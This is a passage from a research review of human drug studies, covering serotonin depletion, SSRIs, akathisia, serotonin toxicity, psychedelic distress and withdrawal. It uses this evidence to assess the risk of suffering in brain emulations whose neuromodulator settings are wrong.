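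The drink must have a substantial effect on the brain, because the same dose that leaves healthy volunteers calm makes many recovered patients feel ill again. A small drop in serotonin is therefore an unlikely explanation for the volunteers' calm. *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System* describes a study of 20 people in remission in which 100 g of the mixture temporarily brought back symptoms and 50 g largely did not. Researchers in Oxford gave about 31 g to 24 recovered patients and 24 healthy people. Nobody's mood changed, but the recovered patients began to process emotional material somewhat as depressed people do, and the healthy volunteers showed a weaker shift. In people at risk, tests of emotional processing may therefore detect a serotonin error too small for them to feel.

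Dayan and Huys's model fits this pattern fairly well, because removing serotonin's effect worsened outcomes most when the model also tended to start from its worst thoughts. Someone with few bad thoughts to start from would be affected less. But the model's average outcome also worsened without that tendency, and the healthy volunteers' ratings don't show such a decline. Perhaps the volunteers had few bad thoughts during one quiet afternoon in a laboratory. Depletion studies can't show what weeks of low serotonin would do, and an emulation with serotonin set too low would have that error for as long as it ran.

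### Anxiety after depletion

Low serotonin could cause fear without causing sadness, and Schopman and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 21 studies. Ten measured the effect of serotonin depletion alone in healthy people. Only two of those ten found a rise in anxiety, and in both, other anxiety scales did not show the same rise. Most of the studies were of poor quality, and few had more than 40 participants.

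Anxiety usually has to be provoked, so researchers often added a stressor, such as giving a speech or breathing carbon dioxide. This made no consistent difference in healthy people. In one study of 29 volunteers, tryptophan depletion made women, but not men, more anxious about a simulated speech. Patients with current panic disorder reacted more strongly to air containing 35% carbon dioxide when their tryptophan was low. Several measures showed this effect, which Schopman and colleagues call consistent, but they all come from a single study of 24 patients.

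### Antidepressants in healthy people

SSRIs change serotonin in the opposite direction, at least eventually. They block its reuptake (a feedback error), so serotonin should build up outside the cells. But autoreceptors respond to the build-up by reducing release. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand et al., 2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that serotonin concentrations fall during the first week on an SSRI and rise over the following two. Distress in the first few days may therefore be a reaction to too little serotonin, too much, or the abrupt change.

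The most alarming reports come from a trial in Bangor. Researchers gave 20 healthy people, most of them hospital staff, two weeks on the SSRI sertraline and two weeks on reboxetine, which blocks the reuptake of noradrenaline. The volunteers took the drugs in random order, with two drug-free weeks in between, and nobody knew the order until after the study. About two thirds of the volunteers felt "better than well" on one drug but not the other, and more people preferred sertraline than reboxetine.

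Two women became suicidal on sertraline. The first, aged 30, had felt relaxed on reboxetine. On sertraline she became agitated and visibly restless within a week, with racing thoughts and rapid swings of emotion. Late in the second week she came close to acting on a suicidal impulse that felt as though it came from outside her. She had stopped the drug that day, and within four days she said she was herself again. The second woman, aged 28, became irritable, aggressive and strangely fearless. After her dose doubled to 100 mg, she had suicidal thoughts on two consecutive nights. They eased when she went back to 50 mg and disappeared when she stopped the drug.

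Neither woman seemed depressed, and the timing makes sertraline a plausible cause in both cases, as does the dose in the second. The study monitors had guessed that the first woman was on reboxetine, so they probably did not just see what they expected from an SSRI. Still, the trial was small and had no placebo period, and the researchers pieced together both accounts partly from later conversations. The second woman also had a history of sleepwalking and vivid dreams, which makes her two bad nights hard to interpret. The cases show that a healthy person can react this way but give no useful estimate of how often it happens.

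The second woman's score for negative feelings did not change between the two drugs, and she kept her diary brief because she feared that people would think she was crazy. The details emerged only after she mentioned them in passing in a group discussion. The droperidol volunteers had hidden their distress for similar reasons.

Both women had signs of akathisia. On sertraline, 45% of the volunteers had jaw stiffness or something similar, a side effect more typical of dopamine blockers. Sertraline acts selectively on serotonin, so it may have disturbed the dopamine system indirectly. Other volunteers had akathisia or emotional blunting without becoming suicidal, and the researchers suspected that having both made the reaction dangerous.

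Larger collections of trials suggest that most reactions are much milder. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues found 130 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in healthy adults, but could pool data from only 11 of them and two unpublished reports. They counted complaints such as nervousness, tremor and abnormal dreams as possible precursors to suicide or violence. These events affected about 15% of people on the drugs and 10% on placebo, and the odds of having them were 1.85 times as high on the drugs (95% interval 1.11 to 3.08). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to antidepressants and risk of suicide and violence*, several psychiatrists objected that none of these events was suicidal or violent. Guy Goodwin, who led one of the larger trials, said his team had regularly rated its volunteers' mood and seen no sign of suicidality.

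The psychiatrists' objection is sound, but nervousness and bad dreams are unpleasant in themselves. On these figures, the drugs cause them in about one in 20 healthy people, though the real rate could be higher or lower because 63 of the 130 trials did not report whether anyone had side effects.

### Emotional blunting

Patients on SSRIs often say that their emotions feel muted. Langley and colleagues looked for signs of this in 66 healthy people, who took escitalopram (20 mg a day) or a placebo for about 26 days. In one task, the volunteers had to learn by trial and error which of two options was usually rewarded, and notice when the better option changed. Models of such tasks typically use the same choice curve as Doya's theory, with the person's reinforcement sensitivity, β, in place of the gain. If one option's learned value is 0.5 higher than the other's, a person with a β of 6 chooses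 it 95% of the time, and a person with a β of 3 chooses it 82% of the time.

The escitalopram group's β was lower by 2.77 (90% interval 0.40 to 5.29), although ordinary measures such as the number of errors did not differ clearly. In a second task, people on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a choice that had just earned a reward, which is consistent with a lower β. The lower β complicates Doya's theory, in which noradrenaline rather than serotonin sets β.

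It is unclear whether these volunteers felt blunted. The two groups did not differ on the mood questionnaires. The only clear difference on any questionnaire was that people on escitalopram had more trouble reaching orgasm, which could reflect reduced pleasure or a purely physical effect. A lower β means that rewards and punishments influence choice less, which could happen even if they feel the same. Langley and colleagues present the link between lower β and blunting as a possibility.

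It is also unclear whether SSRIs dull good and bad experiences equally. Langley and colleagues cite an experiment in which a week on an SSRI weakened the brain's response to both pleasant and unpleasant stimuli. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025), a brain-imaging study with the same design as Langley and colleagues' and probably many of the same volunteers, found that the drug reduced learning from punishment. If SSRIs mainly weaken the response to punishment, a moderate excess of serotonin might protect an emulation from some distress. If they weaken responses to good and bad experiences alike, the emulation would also lose some pleasure and might never complain about it.

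### Noradrenaline and yohimbine

In the Bangor trial, reboxetine, which blocks noradrenaline's reuptake, was mostly tolerable. Both women who became suicidal on sertraline had felt calm on reboxetine. Two other volunteers became depressed on reboxetine and compared the feeling to the low mood that can follow childbirth, but neither had suicidal thoughts.

Yohimbine raises noradrenaline by blocking the autoreceptors that limit its release from neurons, rather than by slowing its removal. The effect depends heavily on who takes it. In 1987, Dennis Charney and colleagues reported that yohimbine caused panic attacks in more than half of 68 patients with panic disorder or agoraphobia, but in only one of 20 healthy people. Steven Southwick and colleagues later gave it to 20 men with post-traumatic stress disorder. Fourteen of them had panic attacks and eight had flashbacks.

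A healthy person's resistance to yohimbine may depend partly on serotonin. Schopman and colleagues include a 1995 experiment by Goddard and colleagues on 11 healthy volunteers. Tryptophan depletion alone made them no more anxious or nervous, but when they also took yohimbine, they were more nervous than on yohimbine alone (p < 0.005). Their anxiety ratings did not show this difference, and their tryptophan may not have fallen far enough. The finding needs repeating in a larger group, but it raises the possibility that two errors in an emulation's neuromodulators could together cause distress even if one of them alone would go unnoticed.

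### Overdriving one serotonin receptor

An SSRI raises serotonin at all serotonin receptor subtypes, as would an emulation that released too much serotonin. Psilocybin and LSD strongly stimulate a few subtypes, which is closer to a gain error at particular receptors. Franz Vollenweider's laboratory in Zurich found that the 2A receptor matters most for these drugs' effects. In 1998 it reported that ketanserin, which blocks 2A receptors, prevented psilocybin's effects when volunteers took ketanserin first, and it later found the same with LSD. Ketanserin also blocks some other receptors, but its action at the 2A receptor is the best explanation for both results.

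Overstimulating this receptor can be frightening, especially at high doses. In eight psilocybin trials pooled by the Zurich group, with 110 healthy people in total, strong dysphoria or panic occurred only at the two highest dose levels, and in a small minority. In a high-dose study at Johns Hopkins University, 11 of 36 volunteers reported strong or extreme fear at some point in the session. Yet about two thirds of the 36 later ranked the session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives.

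Both laboratories excluded people with serious psychiatric conditions, prepared the volunteers for what might happen, and kept someone with them who could reassure them. The volunteers also knew that the drug would wear off within hours. An emulation with overactive 2A receptors would have none of these protections unless its builders provided them, and the state would last until someone corrected the setting. Surveys of people who took psychedelics outside the laboratory give a better idea of what happens without such care.

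### MDMA after haloperidol

*Acute psychological and physiological effects of MDMA ("Ecstasy") after haloperidol pretreatment* (Liechti and Vollenweider, 2000) provides the clearest evidence that errors can interact. In this trial, neither MDMA nor haloperidol was very unpleasant alone. MDMA releases serotonin and, in animals, dopamine. The haloperidol injection (1.4 mg) should have occupied about 60% of D2 receptors, roughly as much as amisulpride did in the week-long trial.

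Fourteen healthy people each attended four sessions, at least ten days apart, and received MDMA, haloperidol, both drugs or a placebo, without knowing which. On MDMA alone, they felt well and sociable, and after two hours they were less anxious than on placebo. Haloperidol alone raised anxiety slightly. One person became markedly anxious on it, but eight of the 14 could not tell it from placebo.

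With both haloperidol and MDMA, much of the euphoria disappeared. After 75 minutes, anxiety was higher than on haloperidol alone, even though MDMA alone had not raised it at that point. The volunteers also had more "anxious derealisation", a frightening sense that the world is unreal, which neither drug had caused by itself. The bad phase lasted less than an hour, and then the effects became more like the usual effects of MDMA. The table shows how many of the 14 volunteers reported each side effect.

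| Side effect | Placebo | Haloperidol | MDMA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Inner tension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Difficulty concentrating | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Fatigue | 2 | 11 | 4 | 7 |

If the two drugs acted independently, about six people should have been restless on the combination and about three should have felt inner tension. The number who were restless was close to that, but more than twice as many as expected felt tense. With only 14 people, the excess in tension could partly be chance, but the anxiety scores also suggest an interaction.

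Vollenweider's group had earlier found a similar result with psilocybin. Haloperidol reduced the drug's euphoria and increased anxious derealisation, but again caused no derealisation when given alone. Liechti and Vollenweider suggest that the unpleasant state arises when serotonin activity, or activity at D1 receptors, is high while the D2 signal is low. The D1 explanation is plausible because haloperidol leaves most D1 receptors free. The trial can't separate the two explanations, but in both, the balance between signals matters more than the level of any single one.

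Testing one parameter at a time could therefore miss distressing combinations. A builder might halve the D2 response and see little change, then restore it, raise serotonin and see mood improve. The builder might conclude that both settings were safe, even though the two together could be distressing.

### Direction, receptor and susceptibility

Whether a neuromodulator is set too high or too low is a poor guide to whether the error will cause distress. Reboxetine and yohimbine both increase noradrenaline signalling, but reboxetine calmed several volunteers and yohimbine can cause panic. Langley and colleagues found that escitalopram, which increases serotonin signalling, reduced people's sensitivity to reward, and they cite an experiment in which serotonin depletion did much the same.

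Knowing which receptors an error affects is more useful than knowing the total amount of serotonin. If an emulation released too much serotonin everywhere, its autoreceptors could limit the damage, and opposing effects at different receptor subtypes might partly cancel out. If only its 2A receptors responded too strongly, nothing would offset this, and serotonin levels could look normal, so a reviewer who checked only those could miss the problem.

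A person's psychiatric history is the best predictor of how they will react to serotonin depletion or yohimbine. Builders could therefore reduce the risk somewhat by scanning someone who has never had depression, panic attacks or post-traumatic stress. But this doesn't guarantee resilience, since the two women in Bangor had no psychiatric history.

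## Patient records and user surveys: akathisia, serotonin toxicity and distressing psychedelic experiences

Drugs have left some patients frantic for months and raised serotonin to life-threatening levels in others. No ethics committee would let researchers do either to healthy volunteers. People who take psychedelics on their own also sometimes have worse experiences than laboratory volunteers do. Patient records and user surveys show how severe the distress can become and how long it can last. They are weaker evidence about causes, because most of these people were ill or had chosen to take the drug, and few of the studies had a placebo group.

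### What akathisia is like for patients

Akathisia is mostly a side effect of antipsychotics that block D2 receptors, so its most likely counterpart in an emulation is a gain error. In *Unravelling subjectivity, embodied experience and (taking) psychotropic medication*, a 35-year-old man on trifluoperazine, an older drug of this type, said he once ran so far that he no longer knew where he was. In *Akathisia*, Halstead, Barnes and Speller (1994) examined 120 long-stay patients with schizophrenia. Those who felt the inner restlessness of akathisia also reported marked tension, panic, irritability and impatience, but akathisia was not associated with depression.

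Some of the most vivid descriptions come from people who had no psychiatric diagnosis that could explain their distress. In the 1950s, doctors prescribed reserpine for high blood pressure. It stops neurons from loading dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin into vesicles, which is a level error in all three. *Antidepressants and Violence* quotes reports from the time. One man was anxious and tearful on the first day, and panicked so badly on the second night that his doctors stopped the drug. Another patient said, "I'm afraid of some of the unusual impulses I have". High blood pressure doesn't explain such reactions, but because reserpine depletes all three neuromodulators at once, we can't tell which was responsible.

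Thomas Barnes, one of Halstead's co-authors, designed the rating scale that most researchers now use. A clinician watches the patient sit and stand, then asks how aware the patient is of feeling restless and how distressing it is. The clinician scores the restless movements, the awareness and the distress from 0 to 3 each, then gives a global score from 0 (absent) to 5 (severe). Someone who paces but reports no inner restlessness gets a global score of 0 and has pseudoakathisia. In Halstead's sample, 24% had chronic akathisia and another 18% had pseudoakathisia, so more than four in ten of the affected patients moved restlessly without reporting the feeling.

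Some of those patients may have felt more than they said. In another article called *Akathisia*, Poyurovsky (2025) warns that patients differ in how well they can describe the feeling or connect it with their medication, and he treats pseudoakathisia the same way as ordinary akathisia. The scale can also underrate people who feel restless but sit still, because a global score above 2 (mild) requires visible movements as well as the feeling. Many of the outwardly calm droperidol volunteers in Bangor would therefore have scored low. Only the questions about awareness and distress would be useful for an emulation without a body.

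### How common akathisia is

Van Putten, May and Marder (1984), in *Akathisia With Haloperidol and Thiothixene*, followed newly admitted patients with schizophrenia. Within six hours of a single 5 mg dose of haloperidol, 40% had akathisia, and on 10 mg a night 75% had it by the seventh day. With thiothixene, a similar drug, the figures were 20% and 46%. Van Putten and colleagues rated the akathisia after the single dose of haloperidol as moderate in 28%, severe in 17% and very severe in 22%. These percentages total more than 40%, so they must be shares of the patients with akathisia, which would mean that about one in six of all the patients on haloperidol had severe or very severe akathisia within hours. Treatment failed to suppress it completely in half the patients who developed it on haloperidol, and those with resistant akathisia experienced it as anxiety and depression.

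Other estimates are mostly lower and vary widely. Joseph and colleagues give a range of 8% to 76% for patients on medication, while *Drug Efficacy in the Treatment of Antipsychotic-Induced Akathisia* gives 14% to 35%. Ali, Sisay and colleagues (2021), in *Antipsychotic-induced extrapyramidal side effects*, pooled nine studies of patients in ordinary care and estimated 11%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 17%. They found signs of publication bias, so the pooled figure is less reliable than the interval suggests.

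Much of the variation comes from the choice of drug. *Efficacy and tolerability of quetiapine versus haloperidol in first-episode schizophrenia* (Amr, Lakhan and colleagues, 2013) randomly assigned 156 patients in Jordan to quetiapine or haloperidol, and raised the average haloperidol dose to 14 mg over twelve weeks. Akathisia affected 53 of the 78 patients in the haloperidol group and none of the 78 in the quetiapine group. (The paper gives the haloperidol rate as 78%, but 53 out of 78 is 68%.) Thirteen patients assigned to haloperidol never received it, so the rate among those who took it was probably about 82%. Only three people left the trial because of akathisia, so the number of dropouts is a poor measure of how many people are suffering.

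The threshold for counting a case matters too. In a trial of 296 patients with a first episode of psychosis, who took an average of 4 mg of haloperidol or risperidone, 18% had akathisia. That includes the 10.6% of patients who were borderline cases, and without them the rate falls to about 7%. Patients could also take propranolol for akathisia, which probably lowered the rate.

The measured rate of akathisia also depends on how researchers look for it. Two of the studies that Ali and colleagues pooled relied on patients' charts and found akathisia in 5% and 1% of patients. Three others that examined patients found it in 28% or 29%. *Chronic Restlessness With Antipsychotics* says doctors commonly mistake akathisia for anxiety or worsening psychosis, and a doctor who does so will not record it in the chart. But an Indian study that examined 706 people, most of them on a single newer drug, found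 a rate below 1%. *Risk of extrapyramidal symptoms associated with antipsychotic drugs in children and adolescents* covers 37 trials, but they reported movement side effects too inconsistently for anyone to pool akathisia separately.

The illness itself accounts for little of this. Joseph and colleagues cite a pooled akathisia rate of 4% in patients with psychosis who had never taken a dopamine blocker. Two recent case reports of people treated for depression rather than psychosis also suggest that the drugs cause akathisia. *Aripiprazole- and Lurasidone-Induced Akathisia* (Kandra, 2025) describes a 46-year-old man who developed severe akathisia on a low dose of lurasidone and again on a low dose of aripiprazole. It disappeared completely each time he stopped taking the drug.

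The other case involves serotonin. *Akathisia as an Extrapyramidal Side Effect of Fluoxetine* (Ajufo and Basiru, 2021) describes a 69-year-old woman who became restless on cariprazine, a partial agonist at dopamine receptors, and improved after stopping it. Her restlessness returned on fluoxetine, an SSRI, badly enough to keep her awake, and went away within a week of stopping the drug. Cariprazine may have left her more susceptible, and traces of it may have remained in her body. She was also depressed, isolated and recovering from COVID-19. Akathisia is apparently rare on fluoxetine, reported in fewer than one in 1,000 patients, so her case shows at most that a serotonin error can cause akathisia in someone already prone to it.

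For emulations, Van Putten's rates are probably more informative than the pooled 11%. A gain error would start abruptly, as haloperidol did for his patients, and nobody would be adjusting the dose or adding propranolol. Patients in ordinary care also include many who have stayed on a drug because they tolerate it. But 10 mg of haloperidol is a large dose by today's standards, so Van Putten's 75% is not an estimate of the risk from a moderate error.

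### Akathisia and suicide

Doctors have reported patients becoming suicidal soon after akathisia began. Most were young and had just started a strong older antipsychotic. Kalniunas, Chakrabarti and colleagues searched for studies that measured akathisia with a validated scale and related it to suicidal thoughts or acts (*The relationship between antipsychotic-induced akathisia and suicidal behaviour*, 2021). Four studies out of 362 records qualified, and all four were of low quality.

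Two of the four studies found a link between akathisia and suicidality, but for different ratings of akathisia. In a study of 68 patients, those with suicidal thoughts or behaviour scored higher for the feeling of restlessness, but not for visible movements or on the global rating. In the trial of 296 patients described above, suicidality was linked to the clinician's global rating but not to the patients' own ratings. If akathisia were causing suicidal thoughts, it should usually have peaked first. Akathisia was at its worst after a median of 14 days and suicidality after 17, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other two studies, of 86 and 70 patients, found no link.

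A Swedish comparison of 84 patients who died by suicide with 84 other patients is also inconclusive. The odds of suicide were 1.21 times as high in those with a history of akathisia, but the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 3.33, so the data fit anything from less than half the odds to more than three times the odds. Restlessness can also come from the illness itself. *The Importance of Suicide Risk Formulation in Schizophrenia* cites a study in which agitation and motor restlessness were much more common in 20 patients who died by suicide than in 20 living patients, which could reflect akathisia, acute psychosis or both.

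*Antidepressants and Violence* describes a consensus that akathisia can be linked to suicide. Kalniunas and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out this link, and their more cautious view fits the studies better. The case reports and the two suicidal reactions to sertraline in the Bangor trial still deserve some weight, because a small average effect could hide a severe effect in a few patients.

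### Serotonin toxicity

Serotonin toxicity usually requires either an overdose or two drugs that raise serotonin in different ways. The most dangerous combination is an SSRI with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant. The inhibitor disables an enzyme that breaks down serotonin inside neurons, so they have more to release. The SSRI blocks reuptake, so the serotonin they release stays outside the cells. Autoreceptors normally restrain release but can't fully offset both changes.

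The formula for the background dopamine level, C = Km × r / (Vmax − r), shows roughly how the two changes combine. Suppose serotonin neurons normally release serotonin at a tenth of the reuptake pump's maximum rate, so r = 0.1 × Vmax.

| Change | Serotonin level, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Release doubles | 2.25 |
| A reuptake blocker raises Km fivefold | 5 |
| Both | 11.25 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the autoreceptors. But the two effects multiply, because Km multiplies the rest of the formula. In an emulation, a missing breakdown step and a weak reuptake pump would be feedback errors, and together they could cause a much larger error in the neuromodulator level than either would alone.

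Overdoses show the same pattern in people. *Moclobemide poisoning* (Isbister, Hackett and colleagues, 2003) reviewed overdoses of moclobemide, a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. Serotonin toxicity developed in one of the 33 patients who took it without another serotonin-raising drug, but in 11 of the 21 who combined it with one. About 14% of overdoses on SSRIs alone cause serotonin toxicity. It is far rarer at prescribed doses. *Antidepressants and the serotonin syndrome in general practice* (Mackay and colleagues, 1999) estimated 0.4 cases per 1,000 patient-months on one antidepressant, nefazodone. The true rate was probably higher, because about 85% of the doctors surveyed had never heard of the condition.

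Most toxicologists now diagnose it with the Hunter criteria, which Dunkley, Isbister and colleagues (2003) derived from 2,222 overdoses treated in Newcastle, Australia. The criteria rely heavily on clonus, a rhythmic series of muscle jerks that a doctor can often set off by bending the foot upwards. A patient who has taken a serotonin-raising drug meets them with any one of the following:

- spontaneous clonus
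- clonus that the doctor sets off, with agitation or sweating
- clonus of the eyes, with agitation or sweating
- tremor with overactive reflexes
- rigid muscles, a temperature above 38°C, and clonus of the eyes or clonus that the doctor sets off

Compared with the judgement of a clinical toxicologist, these rules caught 84% of cases and correctly excluded 97% of the other patients.

Boyer and Shannon (2005), in *The Serotonin Syndrome*, describe a condition that ranges from mild to fatal. Mild cases involve tremor, sweating and a fast heartbeat, which patients may put up with for weeks. Moderate cases add fever, agitation and unusual watchfulness. In severe cases, patients become delirious, their muscles turn rigid, and their temperature can pass 41°C, which can lead to seizures, kidney failure and death.

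Much of what kills these patients happens outside the brain. Rigid, jerking muscles produce most of the heat, which damages muscles and other organs. An emulation of a brain alone couldn't overheat, so it would avoid the most dangerous part of the illness. It's unclear how much of the distress it would avoid. A pounding heart and high fever are frightening, and a temperature of 41°C can cause delirium whatever the serotonin level. But patients can be agitated without a fever, which suggests that excess serotonin also acts on the brain directly.

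The medical literature contains little about how serotonin toxicity feels. Agitation is the only mental symptom in the Hunter criteria, and doctors judge it from behaviour. Delirious patients can't give a clear account at the time and may remember little afterwards. The people in the Newcastle study had also taken overdoses, mostly on purpose, so many of them were in despair before the drugs took effect. Serotonin toxicity is therefore much weaker evidence about suffering than akathisia is, though it is good evidence that combined errors can overwhelm the brain's feedback.

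### Distressing experiences on psychedelics

People report bad trips far more readily. Most of the evidence concerns psilocybin and LSD, so it is relevant to emulations with the wrong gain at serotonin 2A receptors. Carbonaro, Bradstreet and colleagues (2016), in *Survey study of challenging experiences after ingesting psilocybin mushrooms*, asked 1,993 people online about their worst experience on mushrooms. For 39%, it was among the five most challenging experiences of their lives. About 11% had put themselves or someone else at risk of physical harm, and 2.7% got medical help. Among those whose experience was more than a year old, 7.6% had sought treatment for lasting psychological symptoms. Three cases appeared to be linked to the onset of lasting psychosis, and three to attempted suicide.

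Barrett, Bradstreet and colleagues (2016) used answers from the same survey to build the Challenging Experience Questionnaire. It has 26 items, each rated from 0 to 5, in seven groups: fear, grief, physical distress, insanity (mainly the fear of losing one's mind), isolation, paranoia and the sense of dying. These groups make it more informative than a single anxiety score, because two people could have the same total when one was grieving and the other was convinced that strangers meant to harm them. The range of experiences also suggests that one receptor error could have very different effects depending on the person and the situation.

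Carbonaro's survey included only people who had had a difficult trip and asked them about their worst one, so none of its percentages is a rate per dose. Someone who had taken mushrooms 50 times and had one terrible trip would report only that trip. People with the most dramatic stories may also have been the most eager to respond.

Simonsson, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) instead surveyed the general population in *Prevalence and associations of challenging, difficult or distressing experiences using classic psychedelics*. Their sample of 2,822 US adults was matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and 613 of them had used a classic psychedelic. About 41% of these users had at some time had a challenging, difficult or distressing experience. 8.9% of users had such experiences that interfered with daily life for longer than a day, and 2.6% had sought professional help after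 the worst one.

These are rates per user over a lifetime, and turning them into rates per dose requires the number of doses. If each dose carries the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one bad experience in n doses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this to 0.41 gives a p of 41% if everyone took a single dose, about 5% if everyone took ten, and about 1% if everyone took fifty. This calculation is still too simple, because people who have a bad first trip often stop, and the risk rises with the size of the dose. Simonsson and colleagues also linked harder experiences to a bad frame of mind, a lack of psychological support and taking lithium, a mood stabiliser, at the same time. The link with lithium may reflect another drug interaction or the illness that people take it for.

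Some difficulties last long after the drug has worn off. Evans, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs*, collected accounts from 608 people whose problems had continued for more than a day. The most common were anxiety and fear, existential struggle, feeling cut off from others, and feeling that oneself or the world was unreal. About a third had problems for over a year and a sixth for over three years. Everyone in the sample had lasting problems, so these figures measure how long such problems continue, not how often they occur. They suggest that correcting a receptor setting might not immediately end the distress it had caused, because the person has learned something frightening.

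Health records show the most serious cases without depending on who answers a survey. Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency Department Visits Involving Hallucinogen Use and Risk of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, followed more than nine million people in Ontario. Of the 5,217 who had gone to an emergency department because of a hallucinogen, 4% were diagnosed with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder within three years, against 0.15% of everyone else. Adjusting for other drug use and earlier mental illness reduced the difference in risk from about 21-fold to 3.5-fold. Some of the remaining difference may also arise because some people were already becoming ill when they took the drug, and very few users end up in an emergency department.

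Many people are still glad to have had a hard experience. In Carbonaro's survey, 84% said they had benefited from their worst trip. More difficult trips were associated with larger lasting gains in well-being, but longer periods of difficulty were associated with smaller gains. In Evans's sample, about nine in ten still thought that the insights and healing from psychedelics could be worth the risks in a supportive setting. Enthusiasts may be overrepresented in both surveys, and later approval doesn't show that the experience was bearable at the time. People also often find meaning in an ordeal once it is over, but an emulation with a permanent error couldn't do this because its ordeal would not end.

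### Duration, insight and ways out

The three states differ in how long they last, whether people know the cause, and what can end them.

| | Akathisia | Serotonin toxicity | Psychedelic distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual duration | Days to months, sometimes years | Often about a day once the drugs stop | Hours, with problems for months or years in some people |
| Insight into the cause | Often poor | Poor in severe cases | Usually good, though people can lose it at the peak |
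| Ways to end it | Lower or change the dose, or add another drug | Stop the drugs, sedate and cool the patient | Wait, with reassurance or a sedative if needed |

Serotonin toxicity can kill but is usually brief, while akathisia rarely endangers the body but can last more than three months, at which point it is classed as chronic. Akathisia is therefore the more worrying precedent for an emulation that would keep running. How long most of these reactions last also depends on how fast the body clears the drug. Nearly half of the published cases of suicidal behaviour with akathisia involved depot injections, which release an antipsychotic into the body over weeks. Patients cannot remove the drug once it is injected, and in this respect they are more like an emulation with a wrong parameter than patients who can stop taking tablets are.

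Knowing the cause seems to help. People who take mushrooms usually know that a drug is responsible and that its effects will wear off, and Evans and colleagues found that difficulties tended to be shorter when people knew which drug they had taken and how much. A patient with akathisia may not know that a drug is the cause. Poyurovsky describes some patients who suddenly begin to ask the same questions repeatedly, seeking reassurance, which staff could easily take for a new symptom of the illness. If staff mistake akathisia for psychotic agitation, they may raise the dose of the drug that is causing it. An emulation with wrongly set neuromodulators would have no drug to explain its distress, so both it and its builders might blame its circumstances or its personality.

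Treating akathisia can also cause side effects or more akathisia. Poyurovsky recommends cutting the antipsychotic dose by 25% to 50% or switching to another drug, but either change can cause withdrawal akathisia. In his trial, about one in six patients on propranolol stopped because of side effects. He considers mirtazapine effective at 15 mg a day but warns against 30 or 45 mg, because higher doses affect noradrenaline more and may bring the restlessness back.

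## Withdrawal: distress when a signal no longer matches an adapted brain

Stopping a drug can be as distressing as taking it. Someone who stops after months of use soon returns to roughly their pre-drug neuromodulator levels, but may feel agitated, frightened or ill for weeks. The usual explanation is that their brain has adapted to the drug and has not yet adapted back. If so, a builder can't assume that a serotonin level that is normal for most people is safe for an emulation.

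### How a normal level becomes a wrong one

Cells that receive too much of a neuromodulator for a long time become less sensitive to it. They may remove receptors from their surface, make fewer new ones, or weaken the chemical reactions that the receptors start. Cells that receive too little do the reverse. Either way, the cells' response drifts back towards normal while the level of the neuromodulator stays abnormal.

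The simplest description is

effect = level × sensitivity

where all three equal 1 in a brain that has never met the drug. Suppose that a drug doubles the level. Every two weeks, sensitivity moves half of the remaining distance towards the value that would bring the effect back to 1.

| Time | Level | Sensitivity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First day on the drug | 2 | 1 | 2 |
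| After two weeks | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| After several months | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First day off the drug | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two weeks off | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Eight weeks off | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the first day off the drug, the level is correct, but the effect is half of what it should be. Restarting the drug would fix this at once, because doubling the level offsets the halved sensitivity (2 × 0.5 = 1). Stopping gradually would make the drop in effect smaller. If sensitivity has time to adjust fully between dose cuts, the effect just after each cut equals the new level divided by the old one. One large cut takes the effect down to 0.5, but four cuts of equal proportion never take it below 0.84.

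Conversely, if a drug halves the level, sensitivity rises to 2, and the effect jumps to twice normal when the drug stops.

The model is crude, since real cells adapt in several ways at different speeds. But it shows that if an emulation's builders copied the sensitivity and left out the process that changes it, the effect would stay at 0.5 for as long as the program ran.

### Opioids and the surge in noradrenaline

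Opioid withdrawal is a good test of this account because researchers know a lot about what adapts. *Mechanism of opioid addiction and its intervention therapy* describes the adaptation in the locus coeruleus. Morphine and similar drugs activate opioid receptors on its neurons, which inhibits adenylyl cyclase, an enzyme that makes the signalling molecule cAMP. With less cAMP, the neurons release less noradrenaline, and the person becomes drowsy and breathes more slowly. Over repeated doses, cAMP and noradrenaline release return to normal. Without the opioid to inhibit it, the adapted enzyme then makes too much cAMP.

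These neurons follow the mirror-image version of the model. According to *Direct Facilitatory Role of Paragigantocellularis Neurons in Opiate Withdrawal-Induced Hyperactivity*, their firing rate drops at first under morphine, drifts back towards its old level during long exposure, and rises far above it in withdrawal. At least part of the change lies within the locus coeruleus itself, because its neurons become overactive even in brain slices from morphine-treated rats once researchers trigger withdrawal with naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors.

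Other experiments on rats connect the extra noradrenaline with distress. *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence* reports that noradrenaline rose in the central amygdala during withdrawal. Rats normally learn to avoid a place where they have been in withdrawal, and blocking noradrenaline's beta receptors in the central amygdala weakened this avoidance. *Involvement of Noradrenergic Transmission in the PVN on CREB Activation, TORC1 Levels* describes a proposal that the unpleasantness depends on fibres from two groups of noradrenaline neurons that are smaller than the locus coeruleus and lower in the brainstem. If that is correct, an emulation could be in an aversive state even if its locus coeruleus were not overactive.

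In people, the main test is whether restraining noradrenaline relieves withdrawal. Clonidine and lofexidine restrain it by activating alpha-2 receptors, including the autoreceptors that yohimbine blocks. The US public health agency, the CDC (2022), says both drugs reduce the severity of withdrawal more than placebo does when people abruptly stop heroin or methadone. *A Review of Alpha‑2 Adrenergic Agents Implicated in Opioid Use Disorder* describes an eight-day trial in which people on lofexidine had lower scores by the third day on a questionnaire about how withdrawal feels. They also had more dizziness, low blood pressure and slow heartbeats.

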